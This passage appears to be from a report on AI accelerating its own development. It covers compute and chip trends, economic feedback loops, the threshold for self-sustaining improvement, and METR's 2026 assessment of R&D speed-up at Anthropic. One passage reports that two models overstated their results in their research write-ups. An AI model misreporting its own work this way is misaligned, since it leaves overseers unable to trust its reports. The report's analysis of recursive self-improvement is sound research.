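| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
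| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Worldwide AI computing capacity, as of January 2026 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

Yudkowsky's 1996 series began with computing speed doubling every two years. Of these measures, performance per dollar is the closest to his and has grown by far the slowest. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. It has grown 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent, but the growth has been uneven. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

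The pace looks much the same over a longer period. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 in 2016, a doubling roughly every 21 months. So there is no sign yet that AI has shortened this doubling time.

Worldwide capacity has grown much faster. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 3.3-fold a year, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in January 2026. Growth was probably already slowing by then. Installed capacity is the sum of past sales minus retired chips, so it can't grow faster than sales for long. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled about every 9 months.

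Training compute has grown fastest because companies have also trained for longer and used more of the world's chips at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it grows fivefold a year for leading language models. A few companies can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows only until they are using most of it. They are still some way from that limit, since Epoch AI finds that other organizations hold much of the world's AI compute.

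### What paid for the growth

Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. Measured in doublings, three-quarters of the growth in computing power came from higher spending and one-quarter from better performance per dollar.

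Better technology seems to account for a larger share of the growth if one counts chips instead of dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every 9 months from 2019 to 2025, as the number of chips and the power of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. But more powerful chips also cost more. The GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much.

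If spending stopped growing, the computing power of new chips would double every 20 months instead of every 9. If computing power per dollar keeps improving at its present rate, buyers have to spend about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before to keep the 9-month pace. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that investment grew 1.7-fold a year and the economy stayed the same size, it would pass 10 percent of GDP in about four years and equal the whole economy in a little over eight. The present pace therefore has to end within a decade unless chips improve much faster or AI makes the economy grow much faster.

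### From a design to a running chip

AI could make chips improve faster by shortening the steps between an idea and a working data centre. These are typical times today:

| Step | Time today | What faster thinking could shorten | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | Two years or more | Most of it, if simulations speed up too | Tests on finished chips |
| Manufacture and packaging | Four to six months | Queues, faulty batches and repeat attempts | The physical and chemical processing |
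| New chip factory and its machines | Two to four years | Planning and the design of the machines | Building, installing and adjusting them |
| Data centre of one gigawatt | About two years | Planning and scheduling | Construction and deliveries |
| Power supply | Months to many years | Engineering studies and applications | Turbines, cables and public consent |

Chip design could speed up more than building or powering chips, because it is mostly thinking and simulation. AI already does some of this work. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than layouts that took engineers months. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego team had not trained the system properly.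 More recently, Google's AI system AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for one of its AI chips.

Even if Google's first result holds, saving three months on a two-year project shortens it by only an eighth. A large reduction would require AI to take over nearly every stage of design, including verification, where engineers look for faults before the factory makes the chip.

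Verification matters because a fault missed in the design can send a chip through the factory a second time. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, wrote in 2021 that an advanced wafer can take 14 to 20 weeks to process and about six more to package and test. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 5 to make, and a fault in the first version adds 6 more, for a total of 35 months. If AI designs the chip in one month and finds the fault in simulation, the total falls to 6 months. Designing it in a day would save only about one month more.

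Wafers spend some of their manufacturing time queuing between machines, and better scheduling could reduce that. But a wafer goes through hundreds of steps in order, and each layer has to be in place before the next goes on top. Faster thinking helps least with developing new manufacturing processes, which have provided much of the long-run improvement in chips. Engineers develop these processes by running trial wafers, and every trial takes factory time. AI might learn more from each trial or need fewer of them.

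Existing factories can quickly adopt a better chip design. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell chips accounted for a fifth of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and three-fifths two quarters later. It then takes time for the new chips to outnumber the old ones, whereas a software improvement can reach every existing chip at once. If installed capacity is doubling every 9 months, and from today every new chip is twice as powerful at the same price, the next doubling takes a little over 5 months.

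New factories take longer because they need specialised machines as well as buildings. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips, and it depends on its own suppliers. An AI that designed a better machine would still have to wait for somebody to make the parts, assemble them and get the machine working in a factory.

Data centres are quicker to build. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site, which uses roughly enough power for a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years. This makes the near future fairly predictable, because most of the large sites that will open in the next two years are already under construction or in planning. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit. Meta expects its Hyperion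 site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that capacity first, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months over that period, compared with every seven months since August 2024, as measured by Epoch AI.

### Explosions through chip technology and chip production

Besides the software explosion, Forethought describes two explosions that involve hardware. In a chip technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, which existing factories make. In a chip production explosion, AI and robots also build chip factories, power plants and more robots.

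Diminishing returns are unlikely to stop a chip technology explosion. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, the return to chip research was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. The waits are a more serious problem. If each generation doubled performance but took at least 6 months, progress would stop accelerating once performance was doubling twice a year, as in the fixed-step example. That would still be more than three times as fast as performance per dollar improves today.

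Chip production has a similar limit, because a factory under construction produces nothing. Suppose finished factories and robots can make copies of themselves at a rate a, so that a = 1 means they produce their own value in a year. Each new factory takes τ years to build, so the factories that open today were the work of the smaller economy of τ years ago. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

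and output doubles every 0.69/g years. In months, this gives:

| Building time, τ | Doubling time if a = 1 | Doubling time if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| One year | 15 | 4.8 |
| Two years | 20 | 7.5 |

If factories took no time to build, making them ten times as productive would cut the doubling time by a factor of ten. If they take two years to build, the same improvement cuts the doubling time only from 20 months to 7.5. Robots working around the clock could also shorten the building time, but a forecast needs an estimate of how much.

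Real robots are far from this. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though some kinds grow much faster. Output can't rise much above the trend until new factories open. The one component in short supply is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a robot's joints move accurately. Current supplies would limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output. Production would reach that number in about 15 years at the average growth rate, or in five if it doubled every year.

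In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how long the economy would take to reproduce its machines and buildings if labour were free. On Forethought's podcast, Binder argues that output could double annually even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

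The tables come from real industries, which makes the estimate a better guide than an analogy with bacteria or insects. But the tables describe an economy in which people do the work that is hardest to automate. The estimate starts when robots can do all of that work, so it leaves out the years needed to reach that point. Chip factories may also take longer to copy than the average factory because they depend on so many specialised suppliers.

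### Using better AI to pay for more compute

AI companies can buy more compute long before robots build factories. Better models bring in more revenue or investment, which the company spends on chips that it uses to make even better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can operate within one company through growing revenue, or across a whole economy through growing output.

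More capable models bring in more money, which can be spent on making the next model more capable. The strength of this funding loop can be added to that of the algorithm loop, in which AI improves its own software. As an invented example, suppose a model that is 1 percent more capable brings in 0.5 percent more money, and 1 percent more training compute makes the next model 0.4 percent more capable. Money spent on training then contributes 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If money spent on experiments and AI researchers contributes another 0.15, and the algorithm loop contributes 0.7, the total is 1.05. Because the total is above 1, progress would accelerate, even though better software alone could not have sustained it.

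This loop is clearly running within companies. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, acting on their expectations, fund most of the companies' spending. This funding lets compute grow before revenue does, but it could disappear quickly if investors lost confidence.

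There is much less evidence that the loop works across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the money loop with links between fields of research. Better software helps people design chips, and better chips help people write software. Suppose research in each of these two fields speeds up by 0.7 percent when its own technology improves by 1 percent, and by 0.4 percent when the other field's technology does. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both technologies improve by 1 percent,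 research in each field speeds up by 1.1 percent, so together they accelerate. If the links were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow down.

With more than two fields, or unequal links, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of elasticities exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, as the sum of 1.1 does in the example.

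In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the outcome as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. But the six-year figure comes from one calibration, and the trends behind any such calibration are uncertain. For example, estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year.

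The opposing argument is that AI could "run out of GDP", meaning that companies would have to stop increasing their spending on compute if productivity did not grow fast enough to pay for it. Basil Halperin co-wrote both the explosive model and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that lists this objection, and he is preparing a separate paper on it. The two positions are compatible because the same loop can explode or stall, depending on how much extra output better AI produces.

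Spending that rises 1.7-fold a year would soon overtake an economy that grows 2 or 3 percent a year, but it would never overtake one that doubled every year, as Binder thinks a fully automated economy could. The difficult period comes before growth speeds up, when AI companies need more money each year and AI has not yet done much to raise output in the rest of the economy.

### Money, electricity and local consent

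The industry already needs large sums beyond its own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The Information, a technology news site, used similar costs and a McKinsey projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030 to estimate a total cost of nearly $7 trillion, and described capital as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading developers. Both may be right about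 different companies. The Information interviewed executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, smaller firms that rent out chips, while Anthropic is among the companies that investors most want to fund.

Costs also vary a lot. Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the same budget would build about 50% more capacity than at Huang's price.

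Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more with each watt. The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months and the record for computing capacity every 7, which implies that computing per watt doubles about every 23 months. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. By July, Epoch AI estimated AI's total power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's.

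Thirty gigawatts is only about 1 percent of the world's electricity supply, which averages some 3,500 gigawatts. But if AI used that much and its demand doubled every 10 months, as the record for power use at a single site has, it would equal today's entire supply in under six years. Long before then, developers would have to wait for power stations and transmission lines. Companies can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, if they can get the turbines.

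Local residents can also stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. So far, opposition has probably moved construction elsewhere more than it has slowed construction overall, since the world spent $60 billion on AI chips alone in one quarter of 2025. It could matter more as sites get larger and fewer places have enough power. An AI that thinks faster would still face this obstacle, because residents and councils need time to decide and may say no.

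### How far away the physical limits are

The best-known limit on computing is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts to perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, the minimum is 3 × 10^−18 joules per operation. The chip uses over 200,000 times that much, so its energy efficiency could double about 18 times before reaching the limit.

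With computing per watt doubling every 23 months, 18 doublings would take more than 30 years. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, all 18 would take less than four years. Ordinary transistors would stop improving well before Landauer's limit, because they need a strong signal to work reliably and lose energy in their wires. But the limit applies only to erasing information, so reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in principle go further. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

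Adding more chips has a limit too, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Computers that released 1 percent as much heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added so far, unless their power came from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI would reach that level after about 15 doublings, which would take almost 13 years at one doubling every 10 months. If spending on computing kept growing at its present pace, it would exceed the size of the American economy several years earlier.

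## What has been measured inside AI companies up to late 2026

Most of the evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from published models, press reports and small public experiments. Companies know far more about their own research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined some of what the company knows, and published their findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

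METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

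### A doubled pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

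When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, could explain the results from public models alone, with no other change of pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

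News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified the finding, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR is more careful because it is unsure how far test scores reflect broader ability. Anthropic's models also now score so high on many of the tests that there is little room left to measure improvement.

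### What METR thinks caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. But training compute was still growing, and extra chips for experiments or for running AI researchers may also have helped. The finding therefore does not show that better software could keep progress accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

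Reasoning models are one possible cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But the first reasoning models came out during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further speed-up after October 2025.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have given that model an unusual amount of compute, or tuned its models to its own tests. METR saw the company's compute data, which is a good answer to the first suggestion, but the second is harder to rule out.

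Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers.

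Of the missing material, the part on bottlenecks matters most for this question, because it could help show whether chips and experiments will hold AI research back. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

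Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. The company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using one of the company's leading indicators, METR calculated that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

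### The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled pace does not tell us whether progress will keep speeding up. For that, Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition with three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each response is an elasticity in the loop between better algorithms and more capable AI.

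Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the return to research, because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, based on Epoch AI's index, which rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points when it grows tenfold. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as more compute does.

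Hardly anyone has evidence on the remaining term, so they ask how large it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Gaining one point takes algorithms about 15 percent better, and with a return of 1, finding them takes about 15 percent more research. If the company adds no people or chips, an AI that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent, or the next point will take longer to reach. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to keep the same pace.

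Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much uplift each point has brought so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview. A fourfold uplift spread over 16 points is ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

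With 9 percent per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. That is several times the strength Naam estimated, but still well below 1. Other plausible inputs change it a lot:

| Change to the calculation | Needed per point | Achieved per point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
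| The uplift applies only to labour, which counts for 55 percent of research effort | 15% | 5% | 0.31 |
| Both of these changes | 7% | 5% | 0.65 |
| The uplift was twofold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |

The loop would be above the threshold with Anson Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress, but far below it with a more cautious reading of the staff survey. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. The survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If algorithms work better at large scale, the figure of 6.5, which comes from adding compute, may not apply to better algorithms.

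The 9 percent is an average, and the return has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift had come with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but could become so soon.

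### How the pace can double below the threshold

The threshold applies to a company that has stopped adding staff and chips. Anthropic is still adding both, and even a weak feedback loop increases the growth that the added staff and chips produce.

Suppose that new staff and chips are enough to double algorithmic efficiency once a year, and that the three terms multiply to 0.5. The better algorithms make AI more useful for research, which brings another half of a doubling. That improvement brings another quarter, and so on:

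1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2

Once the effects have fully accumulated, efficiency doubles twice a year instead of once. If the product is s, the pace is 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop, so a product of 0.56 makes it about 2.3 times as fast. Progress stays at that pace as long as staff and chips keep growing at the old rate, and slows if they stop growing. The sum becomes infinite only when s reaches 1, at which point progress no longer depends on growth from outside.

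A loop of half the necessary strength would therefore roughly double the pace. A loop that has just passed the threshold could do the same, and one year is too short to tell the two apart. Cunningham and colleagues also rely on a survey from the spring, while METR's data run to October and include stronger models.

### Code, surveys and compute

Companies also publish more direct measures of AI's contribution, and code is the easiest to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code, according to Tom's Hardware, which noted that the figures were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. According to an October securities filing, daily code per engineer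 was more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter.

Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated how much the eightfold rise might increase research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output in the simplest model rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The estimate hardly changes with how well coding substitutes for other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it and put the time saved into other work, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times faster to produce all that code. A smaller speedup would explain the same output if coding is a good substitute, because researchers would then spend more time on it.

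But eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 after allowing for this and for AI helping less with the most important code. People may also write programs they barely need because doing so has become easy and fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

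The estimate was stable partly by luck, because the effects of substitution nearly cancel when code output rises about eightfold. With a 45-fold rise, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12 if it is 2. The low figure is hard to believe, because it would require AI to have made coding about 550 times faster. Even so, the code count no longer gives a precise estimate.

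Staff surveys also have problems. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes the fourfold claim to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's own 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much it helps.

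A company's progress speeds up less than its researchers do, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, researchers working 2.8 times as fast make research 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its pace. This may explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its progress while its engineers reported such large gains.

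In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The rise is too large to dismiss, but Claude may not have produced a quarter of the progress, since the work it leads may be the easiest to hand over.

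OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent at the start. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour much more valuable than before, because those chips could have run experiments instead. But the figure measures only the compute used, and we don't know how much research progress it produced.

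If OpenAI published the share of its research spending that goes on running AI, the figure would help test the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the missing term by multiplying this share by how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. From older studies, they estimate that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies. Running AI would then have to take at least half of research spending, and perhaps all of it, to reach the threshold. This assumes that companies spend their money where it helps most.

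### What AI achieves by itself

Tests of whether AI can do research alone have produced much weaker results. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method.

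In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. The researchers repeated the test with a different model and different software around it, and saw the same failures. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that they had also recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards.

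One training method and two papers are a small sample, and companies have stronger models than outsiders can test. Still, the results fit what METR heard at Anthropic. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

AI does much better when the goal is clear and a computer can check the answer. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, the model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude's choice was better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step well is part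 of research, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to keep a whole project on course.

So AI could plausibly have doubled Anthropic's pace by doing most of the engineering, even if it can't yet run the research itself.

If AI were greatly speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR checked several records of discoveries for a change of pace, using January 2026 as a likely turning point. Discoveries had sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but showed no dramatic change for optimisations.

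Optimisations are the most relevant of these to the feedback loop, since they include ways to do the same computation with fewer resources. However, METR could count only public discoveries, and a company that finds a better way to train models has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The review also came out before that autumn's series of AI-written proofs, so it probably understates how much mathematics has sped up.

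### Opposing readings

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's result is more significant than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

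Cotra argues that AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
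3. Researchers now use up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may need to be about tenfold.

This is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models. It is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, but Kwa was writing in July about a period when engineers produced far less code than they did by the autumn, so both estimates could be about right for their dates. Cotra's figure starts from METR's doubling, though, so it isn't independent evidence for that doubling.

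Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz thinks AI could be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Both extrapolations require a self-improvement loop that keeps getting stronger or has already passed the threshold, and METR's doubling does not establish either.

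The result surprised some informed people in the direction Cotra describes. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

METR's figures could be right without AI improving twice as fast in general. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, but not at judgement or at learning in unfamiliar settings. An index of well-specified tasks can't distinguish this from a broad acceleration. Narrow skills could still strengthen the self-improvement loop if they are the ones that improve algorithms, and an AI working on algorithms might find one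 that helps with everything else.

Revenue is a broader measure of usefulness than test scores, but it is also inconclusive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.
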